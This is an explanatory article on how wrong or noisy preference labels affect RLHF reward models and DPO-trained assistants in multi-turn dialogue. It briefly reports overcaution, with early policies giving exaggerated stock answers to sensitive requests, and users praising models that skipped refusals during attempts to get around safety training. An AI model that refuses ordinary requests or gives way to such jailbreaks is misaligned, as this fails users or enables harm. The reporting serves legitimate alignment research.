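# Noisy preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback for multi-turn dialogue

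## How an assistant is trained on judgments of its conversations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about which of its outputs is better. Developers use it where they can recognise good behaviour but can't write down a rule for it, as with a tactful reply or a sensible travel plan. The method became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of post-training, a longer process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. RLHF has some of the noisiest data of these parts because choosing the better of two replies, unlike checking a proof, is often a matter of judgment, and judges make mistakes.

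Much of the research on these mistakes concerns one reply to one prompt, but people mostly use assistants in conversations with several turns. A turn is a user message and the assistant's reply to it. A judge may have to rate a reply before its effect on the rest of the conversation is known. An early error may spoil everything after it, or the assistant may correct it two messages later.

### From a pair of replies to a trained model

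Training usually starts from a model that can already answer questions. The model produces two replies to the same prompt, and a judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Comparing two replies is generally easier than writing a good one, which is a large part of why people use the method.

The AI company Anthropic released a widely used public collection of such labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Workers could also mark how strong their preference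 was, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences. They gave every remaining comparison equal weight, so each label records only which reply the worker chose.

Nobody can label every reply a model might produce. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to give any reply a score. The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons:

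P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are the two replies, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

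To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the labelled pairs, where x is the prompt, y⁺ the reply that the judge chose and y⁻ the one the judge rejected. The loss is small when the chosen reply already scores much higher and large when the rejected reply does. The formula allows for contradictory labels. With a one-point gap, it implies that 27% of labels will favour the lower-scored reply. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted workers' choices on held-out data at close to the rates the formula implies.

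The third step changes the assistant itself. Researchers call the model in training the policy, written π, and treat it as a rule that gives each possible reply y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). They adjust it to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's own replies. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy, normally from before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over replies sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The positive number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

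The penalty is used because the reward model's scores are reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on. Its strength varies widely in practice. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001. Their divergences were typically below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected they could have done without it.

A shorter route skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the objective above: the policy that maximises it has the form

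π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible reply, which is hopeless. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What is left is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

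L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)))]

E is now the average over the labelled pairs, and the other symbols keep their meanings. Each term of the form β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit score that measures how much more likely a reply is under the policy than under the reference model. Training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. The loss has no explicit KL term, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the constraint to the loss's use of the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues compared the method with other training methods on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. They did not test multi-turn training.

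### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

Everything so far concerns one prompt and one reply. Lambert points out that this leaves out much of ordinary reinforcement learning, where each action changes the situation for the next. In standard RLHF, the prompt comes from a fixed dataset and the episode ends after the policy replies.

Take an assistant that helps someone book a trip, in a conversation of five turns:

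1. The assistant asks for the traveller's budget.
2. It gets the travel dates wrong.
3. It corrects the dates.
4. It proposes a plan.
5. It completes the booking.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes such an exchange in the usual way, as a Markov decision process. Let H be the number of turns, here five, and let xₕ and yₕ be the user's message and the assistant's reply at turn h. The state sₕ is the transcript so far, x₁, y₁, …, xₕ. The action is the reply yₕ, which the policy samples from π(· | sₕ). The user then writes the next message, xₕ₊₁, which depends on the transcript but isn't fixed by it, so the transition to the next state is random. For example, a traveller may or may not notice the wrong dates. In training runs, researchers often replace the person with a language model that plays the user; Gao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B. After turn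 H, the whole conversation receives a reward r.

A good reply is then one that leads to good conversations, and the Q-value makes this exact. It is the reward expected after giving a certain reply at a certain point and then following the policy to the end:

Q(sₕ, yₕ) = E[r(whole conversation) | sₕ, yₕ, then π]

The average covers the user's possible messages and the policy's own later replies. Averaging Q(sₕ, yₕ) over the replies that the policy might give at sₕ produces the value of the state, V(sₕ), and the difference between the two is the advantage:

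A(sₕ, yₕ) = Q(sₕ, yₕ) − V(sₕ)

Advantage measures how much better a reply did than a baseline. Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage sets the size of the update. V is the textbook baseline, but there are others. For example, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each sampled output against others sampled from the same prompt.

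Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct booking and 0 otherwise, and the policy gets the dates right at turn 2 of the trip 80% of the time. Suppose also that the conversation ends in a correct booking 90% of the time if the dates are right, and still 60% of the time if they are wrong, because the assistant often corrects itself later. Then V = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, so the right dates have an advantage of +0.06 and the wrong dates have an advantage of −0.24. In the conversation above, the booking went through and the reward was 1, even though the reply at turn 2 was bad. That bad reply can't be identified from the final reward alone. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each turn contributed to the result.

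### Where a label can attach

A judge can be asked about a conversation at three levels of detail.

| Label | What the judge assesses | In the trip conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Last-turn label | Two final replies that follow the same earlier conversation | Two versions of the booking message at turn 5, with turns 1 to 4 identical |
| Turn-level label | One turn inside a conversation | A low score for turn 2, a high one for turn 3 |
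| Conversation-level label | A whole conversation | These five turns against another conversation that began with the same request |

The workers who labeled Anthropic's data made a choice at every turn, but training treats each comparison as a separate last-turn label, with a transcript up to that point followed by two candidate replies. A conversation with four comparisons becomes four such labels, with transcripts of growing length. According to Gao and colleagues, developers usually treat the first H − 1 turns, plus the user's last message, as one long prompt x, and train the policy only on the final reply. Rafailov and colleagues used the Anthropic data this way. This is convenient because every formula for single replies then applies unchanged.

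The drawback is that the earlier turns become fixed context. If the training pair consists of two versions of turn 5, the wrong dates at turn 2 are part of the prompt, and the comparison does nothing to make that mistake less likely. Those earlier turns also came from whichever model the workers were talking to at the time. Once in use, the trained policy continues from turns it wrote itself, which may look quite different, a mismatch called covariate shift.

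The contexts in the data can matter a good deal. For their second dataset, on harmlessness, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke bad behaviour and pick the *more* harmful reply, so the conversations got worse as they went on. They later considered this a mistake for training. Beyond the first turn, the data held almost no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, and early versions of the policy gave exaggerated stock answers to anything remotely sensitive.

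Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give another reason not to judge replies one at a time. When the assistant lacks the information to answer well, asking a question may be better than giving the direct answer users normally want, but a judge can hardly tell without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant then does with the response. For example, the budget question at turn 1 may look evasive next to a reply that offers three hotels straight away, and its benefit appears only at turn 4, when the plan fits the traveller's budget. They conclude that judges should compare whole conversations. Judges then don't have to guess how the conversation will continue, but a single verdict on five turns doesn't record that turn 2 was the bad one.

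### What counts as a wrong label

A label can be wrong only relative to some standard, so in experiments, researchers usually assume that every reply has a true score g. They count a label as flipped if the judge chose the reply with the lower g. The flip rate, ε, is the share of labels that are flipped. At ε = 50%, the labels carry no information about which reply is better.

Nobody has access to a true score for human preferences, so researchers construct a substitute. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters, treated its scores as the truth, and used them to label pairs of outputs from a much smaller model. They then deliberately corrupted the labels in three ways.

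Random flips are the simplest kind of label noise. Every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, however obvious the right answer is, as when an inattentive judge clicks the wrong button.

In the second noise model, flips are more likely when the two options are close. The judge prefers a to b with probability σ((g(a) − g(b))/γ), which is the Bradley-Terry model with an added temperature γ. A higher γ makes the judge more erratic. On the Anthropic helpfulness data, γ = 0.53 gives an overall flip rate of 20%. At that setting, the judge errs on half of tied pairs, about 13% of pairs with a one-point gap, and about 2% of pairs with a two-point gap. Under random flips at the same overall rate, the judge would err on 20% of pairs whatever the gap.

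The third kind of noise adds Gaussian error with standard deviation δ to each reply's true score, and the label favors the reply with the higher resulting score. The label is again less likely to be wrong when the true scores are far apart. The researchers meant this to represent a reward model that imperfectly stands in for a human judge.

In the trip conversation, it matters whether labels flip at random or mostly on close calls. Suppose a judge at turn 2 compares a reply with the right dates to one with the wrong dates, which is much worse. If labels flip at random, training will sometimes reward the wrong dates. If they flip mostly on close calls, this will almost never happen, and most errors will be in choices such as that between two wordings of the same itinerary, where a wrong label does little harm.

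All three are simplifications, and none represents a judge who consistently favours longer or more flattering replies, though Lambert lists both among the known biases of preference data. The dialogue experiment also used labels for only the last turn, with the earlier conversation held fixed, so it tested label noise but not multi-turn training.

Human judges add a further difficulty because they can disagree without anyone being mistaken. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. That figure is consistent with almost any flip rate. The workers' rate would be 37% if the researchers were always right, about 25% if both groups made independent errors at the same rate, and zero if the disagreements were all matters of taste. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as a signal among the field's open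 questions.

The Bradley-Terry formula can't distinguish errors from differences in taste, because it assumes each reply has a single score that holds for every judge. If half the judges firmly prefer a cheap flight with a stopover and the other half prefer a more expensive direct one, the two replies get equal fitted scores, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart. A judge who prefers a reply with the wrong dates because it has a nicer layout has made an error, but preferring the direct flight is a matter of taste unless the traveller said at turn 1 that money was tight. In that case, a label favouring the direct flight is wrong.

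## Where wrong labels come from in multi-turn data

A label on a conversation may come from a paid rater, from the user's own later messages, or from a language model acting as judge. Sometimes another model also plays the user. Without true labels to check against, researchers usually measure agreement between two judges rather than the flip rate.

### How often human raters disagree

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites two projects that report higher agreement than the 63% that Bai and colleagues found. In a summarization project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2 points). In a project on following instructions, labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, after a screening that favoured people who shared the researchers' judgments. If two labellers err independently and equally often, 72.6% agreement implies a flip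 rate of about 16%.

Raw agreement is hard to compare across studies, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreements, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often the judges give each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss's kappa extends this to three or more judges.

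*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 for two preference datasets that consist mostly of real users' requests. The lower figure is for MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs of replies to a conversation prompt. Both figures are low even though they use a version of kappa that gives slight disagreements less weight than strong ones.

Agreement can be low even when raters rarely pick opposite winners. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared the verdicts of trained experts and members of the public on the same 209 pairs of replies. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. If a dataset doesn't allow ties, raters have to pick a winner for such pairs anyway, and many of those labels will be little better than random. They lower the agreement rate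 considerably but, like other errors on close calls, do little harm.

Some labels may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of behavioural research in which people made up opinions on the spot because they were asked. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistencies tended to go in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These changes don't prove that the removed raters were wrong, since they may also have held different views. Careless clicking could explain part of the shift in averages, because random ratings pull an average towards the middle of the scale.

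### Judging a turn before the conversation is over

Dialogue adds a source of error that isolated replies don't have, since the benefit of a turn may appear only later. Besides the clarifying question, Lang and colleagues give the example of a seller who opens a negotiation with a very high price, which may look unreasonable but be the first step of a good strategy.

The right label also depends on which assistant will continue the conversation. Suppose that at turn 1 of the trip, a rater chooses between a question about the budget and an immediate offer of three hotels. The hotels lead to a suitable booking 60% of the time. The question leads to one 80% of the time if the assistant makes good use of the answer, but only 50% of the time if it tends to forget the answer by turn 4. Preferring the hotels is therefore correct only if the assistant tends to forget. Because the Q-value depends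 on the policy in this way, a label that was correct early in training can become wrong as the assistant improves.

Lang and colleagues argue about what raters can know, but they give no error rate. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports some figures on how reliably experts judge single turns. It tested how 25 models respond to users in a suicidal or self-harm crisis, and three licensed clinicians labelled a sample of the conversations in two ways. They checked the final reply against a list specific to that conversation, marking each item, such as whether the reply gave a suitable crisis line, as met or not met. They also rated 492 individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and as fit or unfit to send.

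The clinicians gave the same verdict on the checklist 83.4% of the time. Chance would have produced about 54%, so kappa was 0.64. On the individual replies, kappa was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send, which is almost no agreement beyond chance. Rein and colleagues had wanted to measure whether replies got worse as a conversation went on but abandoned that analysis.

The clinicians were answering different questions in the two cases, and whether a message is safe leaves much more room for interpretation than whether it gives a crisis line. Even within the checklist, clinicians agreed most often on items about identifiable content and least often, on 75.1% of items, about whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. Rein and colleagues attribute this lower agreement to their instructions, which didn't specify whether a reply had to state the recognition outright or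 could show it through how it responded.

Kappa can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Clinicians agreed on 85.9% of the checklist items about avoiding a moralizing tone, but kappa was only 0.206 because nearly every reply passed. If the clinicians had considered 95% of individual replies fit to send, a kappa of 0.05 would correspond to 91% agreement. With an even split between fit and unfit, it would correspond to 52.5%. The kappa of 0.64, by contrast, is inflated because it pools items with very different pass rates. Averaged over the seven types of item, the clinicians' kappa was 0.434. Turn-level judging was probably less reliable here, but comparing 0.03 with 0.64 exaggerates the difference. The labels were also made to evaluate models in one delicate domain, and nobody trained a model on them.

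The label can also depend on which turns the judge is told to count. The clinicians graded only the final reply. When Rein and colleagues had AI judges give credit for anything the assistant had done at any turn, 13.5% of the verdicts changed, nearly all from "not met" to "met". In the trip conversation, a judge who grades only turn 5 may mark the assistant down for leaving out a cancellation policy it explained at turn 4. Either rule is defensible, but a dataset that mixes them will contain contradictory labels.

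Turn-level labels look more reliable in older studies of chatbots. In *What is wrong with you?* (2022), three crowdworkers rated every chatbot reply in 119 dialogues averaging eight turns. Their agreement was 0.31 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. They were asked how much they liked each reply, with relevance and interest as a guide.

*User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) compares ratings of individual turns with ratings of whole conversations. The average turn rating correlated with the overall ratings from outsiders who had the transcript, but not with those from participants. One explanation is that participants may forget earlier turns, which outsiders can reread. Later turns also had more effect on the overall rating. A conversation-level label may therefore give too little weight to an early mistake, such as the wrong dates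 at turn 2, particularly if the user provides the label.

### What the user's next message reveals

Users often react to a reply unprompted, for instance by pointing out a wrong date. This implicit feedback is easy to collect, and some methods train directly on the user's next message. It also comes from the person who knows what the request meant.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled 109 conversations from two public collections. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models, and WildChat from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. The researchers marked each user message after the first as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. Negative feedback had four types: complaints with a correction, complaints without one, rephrased requests, and requests for missing information. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.74 on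 the three-way choice and 0.60 when they also sorted negative feedback by type. This suggests that people can recognise feedback fairly well when they have the whole conversation.

The annotators found feedback in most of these messages, and more often late in a conversation:

| Position of the user's message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
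| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study whose annotators had marked feedback in them, so the LMSYS column may overstate how common feedback is.

Developers can't annotate millions of conversations by hand, and automatic detection was much less reliable. When labeling whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini classified 55.4% of messages correctly into the three categories. When it only had to detect whether a message contained feedback, it found 35.9% of the messages that did, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. Its accuracy on this simpler task was 41.6%, lower than on the three-way task. Merging two categories should make the task easier, so these figures are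 rough at best.

A correctly detected complaint can still produce a wrong label. Liu and colleagues assumed that each comment was about the assistant's most recent reply, but acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one. If the traveller noticed the wrong dates only after turn 4, the complaint would count against the good plan in turn 4 instead of the error in turn 2.

In both LMSYS and WildChat, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random requests. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the assistant for not refusing an inappropriate request. Many of the praised conversations in LMSYS were attempts to get around the model's safety training, and users offered encouragement to keep it going. The praise does signal satisfaction, but a developer who wants a harmless assistant would be rewarding the wrong behaviour. More reassuringly, the requests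 that drew praise in WildChat were the best written on average.

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, on this naturally noisy multi-turn data, where the flip rate was neither controlled nor known. Training on LMSYS feedback labeled as positive or negative left Vicuna at 6.09 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and lowered its score on the harder WildBench from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral improved slightly on both. They also had a stronger model rewrite the replies that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint. Training on the rewrites made with the complaint gave lower WildBench scores in all four comparisons.

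Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation for results like these. They had a model write four corrupted versions of each answer to 500 difficult prompts, for example by reversing a condition in a piece of code. Two other models then revised the answers, with or without feedback that explained the fix. The larger model fixed 86.3% of the planted errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. On 1,000 examples with feedback from real users, its rate rose from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's rose from 26% to 53%.

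A strong AI judge then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. For the larger model's revisions, the judge preferred the one that fixed the problem in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real users. For the smaller model's revisions, the figures were 80.9% and 54%. The judge could also declare a tie, so it didn't prefer the revision that left the problem in place in all the remaining cases. But at least where the error was planted, a tie is also a clear failure by the judge.

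The evidence from real users is weaker. A language model with access to the feedback was used to classify whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its classifications agreed with those of human annotators with a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors, but only 0.24 on real conversations. The judge that compared revisions was given only the original request, so it couldn't account for requirements the user mentioned later. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revisions of individual replies, not training, and they left out positive feedback, so their results don't address praise for harmful replies.

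The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because a complaint can help a model repair a reply even when it is a poor label for that reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model check whether each piece of real feedback would apply to everyone who made the same request, and it judged that only 47.9% would. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The later message is useful for writing the next recipe, but it doesn't mean the first one was a bad answer to the original request.

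### AI judges on long conversations

Language models can label conversations far more cheaply than people can. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on choosing between two final replies in conversations with at least four user messages. GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders and was counted as correct only if it picked the labelled winner both times, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. It was correct on 55.7% of the Anthropic helpfulness test data and on about 75% of two other datasets. Three reward models, which score each reply separately and so are unaffected by order, got between 63% and 69% on the Anthropic data, where random guessing would get 50%.

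Longer conversations weren't consistently harder. When the researchers kept only those with at least seven user messages, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.3% on the Anthropic training data, rose from 75.8% to 79.7% on the Nectar dataset, and barely changed on the third dataset.

These scores combine the judge's mistakes with mistakes in the datasets. Ramnath and colleagues found many pairs in which the replies meant the same thing or were equally plausible, yet the data had no label for a tie. Their results for one version of the judge, which first identified the purpose of each message, such as asking a question or giving thanks, help separate the two kinds of mistake. This version agreed with the dataset in both orders of the replies on 59.8% of the Anthropic test pairs, disagreed in both orders on 24.3%, and changed its answer with the order on the other 15.9%. The judge clearly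 failed to settle the pairs where its answer depended on the order, but where it disagreed in both orders, the dataset's label may be wrong.

AI judges did better with the specific questions in *DistressBench*. A panel of three models agreed with individual clinicians at a kappa of 0.732, while the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.640. The panel had the advantage of a majority vote, which removes some of each judge's noise.

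Asking a model which reply is better can give a different result from asking it to apply a checklist. Rein and colleagues took replies that had failed a checklist item and asked the model that wrote each one to choose between it and a reply that met the item. In cases that accounted for 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the item once it saw the item's wording, but it didn't choose that reply as the better message. The experiment couldn't determine whether the models or the clinicians had the better standard, which is a clinical question. But if a developer wants the clinicians' standard, preference labels from these models would often favor the wrong reply.

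### When a model plays the user

A simulated user can introduce errors before any judge sees the conversation. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites findings that simulated users cooperate too readily, that an assistant's success rate depends on the simulator, and that simulated customers understate the differences between groups of real people.

In the trip conversation, an overly cooperative simulated traveller might supply the correct dates again after the mistake at turn 2, whereas a real traveller might give up or not notice the mistake until the booking arrived. A judge could correctly rate the simulated conversation highly, but the label would still overstate how well the assistant does with real people.

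Researchers have compared simulated and real users mainly by their messages. According to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), an AI judge could nearly always identify a simulator that had no persona to imitate. This shows that the messages were unrealistic, but an odd writing style doesn't necessarily change which assistant does better. *SimulatorArena* (2025) adds a more relevant check by comparing the ratings assistants receive after talking to people with their ratings after talking to simulators.

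*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) replayed real conversations and had simulators write the user's next message at each point. It compared these messages with what the person had actually written, including spelling mistakes, capitalization and where the person stopped. Assistants trained with more humanlike simulators scored higher on WildBench. The experiment didn't isolate label noise, since a different simulator changes the conversations themselves as well as any judgments about them.

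### Independent and shared errors

Errors are independent if knowing that one label is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is wrong. They are shared if a common cause, such as a judge's bias towards long replies, makes many labels wrong in the same way. The distinction matters when researchers interpret agreement rates or collect extra votes to clean up their data.

Suppose every judge is wrong on 25% of comparisons. If the errors are independent, two judges will agree 62.5% of the time, and a majority vote among nine will be wrong about 5% of the time.

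Now suppose that one comparison in ten has a feature, such as a confident tone, that misleads every judge, and that on all other comparisons each judge independently errs one time in six. Each judge is still wrong 25% of the time, but two judges now agree 75% of the time, and a majority vote among nine is wrong about 11% of the time. Adding more judges cannot bring this below 10%. These judges agree more often than judges whose errors are all independent, but they are no more accurate individually, and voting removes fewer of their mistakes.

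In a sample of 300 prompts for *TaP* (2025), AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time. The AI annotators may have made fewer careless mistakes, but similar models may also have similar blind spots. A high agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a more direct sign that a model judges less accurately on problems it struggles to solve. They used one model both to repair corrupted answers and to judge repairs by a smaller model. It picked the correct repair 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error itself without feedback, but only 72.2% when it needed feedback. If a developer labels data with a model similar to the policy, wrong labels may therefore be most common on the problems the policy finds hardest.

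Misclicks and arbitrary choices between replies of nearly equal quality are the clearest cases of independent errors. Most other errors are at least partly correlated. Raters who see one turn at a time will tend to undervalue clarifying questions in general. An automatic detector that misclassifies a polite complaint as praise is likely to misclassify similar complaints, and a user simulator that never simulates impatience affects every conversation it is used in.

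Labels within one conversation can also share an error. In Anthropic's data, a single worker made all the choices in a conversation. If that worker believed a false claim the assistant made at turn 1, all their later choices might favour replies consistent with it. Similarly, if a training method applies one verdict on a five-turn conversation to every reply in it, a wrong verdict produces five wrong training signals. Treating such labels as independent would overstate how much evidence the data contains.

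## What wrong labels do to the reward model and the policy

The effect of wrong labels is easiest to work out for a single reply, with no later turns. Suppose a judge compares replies a and b, and a's true score is higher by Δ. Without mistakes, the label favours a with probability σ(Δ), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Now let random mistakes reverse a share ε of the labels.

A label can favour a in two ways. Either the judge chose a and no mistake reversed the choice, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ), or the judge chose b and a mistake did reverse it, which has probability ε(1 − σ(Δ)). The sum is

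P(label favours a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

Here ε counts only the added mistakes, not the choices of the worse reply that Bradley-Terry already allows for.

### Random flips shrink the score gaps

With enough data, the reward model's predicted probability for a pair approaches this observed probability P, so the learned gap approaches log(P/(1 − P)). At ε = 0.2, a true gap of 1 gives P = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.731 = 0.639, and the learned gap is log(0.639/0.361) = 0.57. A true gap of 3 gives P = 0.772 and a learned gap of 1.22.

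| Flip rate ε | Learned gap when the true gap is 1 | Learned gap when the true gap is 3 | Largest possible learned gap | Data needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | no limit | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 25 |

At any flip rate ε below 50%, the reward model still scores the better reply higher, but the gaps between scores shrink, and large gaps shrink the most. Even a reply that every careful judge would prefer wins only a fraction 1 − ε of the labels, which limits the learned gap to log((1 − ε)/ε). Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, using a single artificial pair with a clear winner. The ordinary reward model's probability for the winner settled near 80% at a flip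 rate of 20% and near 60% at a flip rate of 40%. The implicit scores in DPO behaved the same way.

The derivation treats each pair separately, but a reward model has to give each reply one score. Suppose a scores 1.5 points above b, and b scores 1.5 above c. At ε = 0.2, each gap shrinks to 0.80, which would put a about 1.6 points above c. Direct comparisons of a and c imply a gap of only 1.22, so the fitted scores have to be a compromise.

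Because the learned reward gaps are smaller, the policy shifts less toward better replies. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the better reply over the worse one by exp(gap/β). With β = 1, a true gap of 3 multiplies the odds by 20, but the learned gap of 1.22 multiplies them by only 3.4. The policy still moves in the right direction, and a lower β would undo much of the difference. With unlimited data, random flips would therefore be a fairly mild problem.

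### The cost in data

Real datasets are limited, and flips make each label less informative. If n judges compare the same two replies, the better reply's expected lead in votes is n(1 − 2ε)(2σ(Δ) − 1), while the chance variation in the vote count grows as √n. The ratio of the lead to the chance variation is therefore roughly proportional to (1 − 2ε)√n. To keep this ratio constant as the flip rate ε rises, n must grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². A flip rate of 0.2 requires about 2.8 times as much data as with no flips, and a rate of 0.4 requires 25 times as much.

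*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives the same factor in a different way. When labels flip at rate ε, its bound on the policy's estimation error grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε). Such errors usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so offsetting that factor takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. The bound applies to a version of DPO whose loss is corrected for a known flip rate, so even a perfect correction doesn't remove the need for more labels.

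Deliberate flips also add to the errors already in the dataset. If the original flip rate is ε₀ and researchers flip a further share η of the labels at random, the final rate ε satisfies 1 − 2ε = (1 − 2ε₀)(1 − 2η). A dataset with 25% wrong labels has 35% after researchers flip another 20%, and 45% after they flip 40%. This matters for experiments on Anthropic's data, because *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in that data are noisy.

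Im and Li also study how the harm from wrong labels depends on the data. Their theory covers DPO and two related methods, and describes a model after a limited number of training steps, as in practice, rather than at the theoretical optimum. They assume two kinds of prompt, each with its own correct answer, and treat the model's internal representations of them as two clusters of points on a sphere. If the clusters are compact and far apart, the error on new examples stays close to zero until the flip rate comes within a certain distance of 50%. That distance shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of labels. For more diffuse clusters, the required N grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the flip rate and γ measures how compact the clusters are. Halving γ therefore raises the data requirement as much as halving 1 − 2ε does.

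They tested this by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about an AI's attitudes, one about wanting to remove safety precautions and the other about being willing to make acausal trades, which are deals between parties who can't communicate. The model's representations of agreeing and disagreeing statements were 18.3 units apart for the trades but only 5.1 for the safety precautions. As the theory predicts, the model stayed accurate up to a higher rate of flipped labels on the trades. An instruction-tuned version separated both sets further and was more robust to flipped labels, while a smaller model separated them less and was less robust. Data quality therefore depends partly on the model that learns from it. But these tests involved a choice between two fixed answers, and the theory's clusters are very different from the range of replies an assistant could write, let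 alone a whole conversation.

### How far win rates fall

Gao, Alon and Metzler used their three types of noise in an early controlled study of how flipped labels affect a trained policy. The policy, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, had two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts and writing the next reply in Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. For each prompt, they sampled eight outputs, grouped them into four random pairs, and labelled the pairs with a chosen type and rate of noise. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO and measured its win rate, the share of held-out prompts on which its output had a higher true score than the starting model's.

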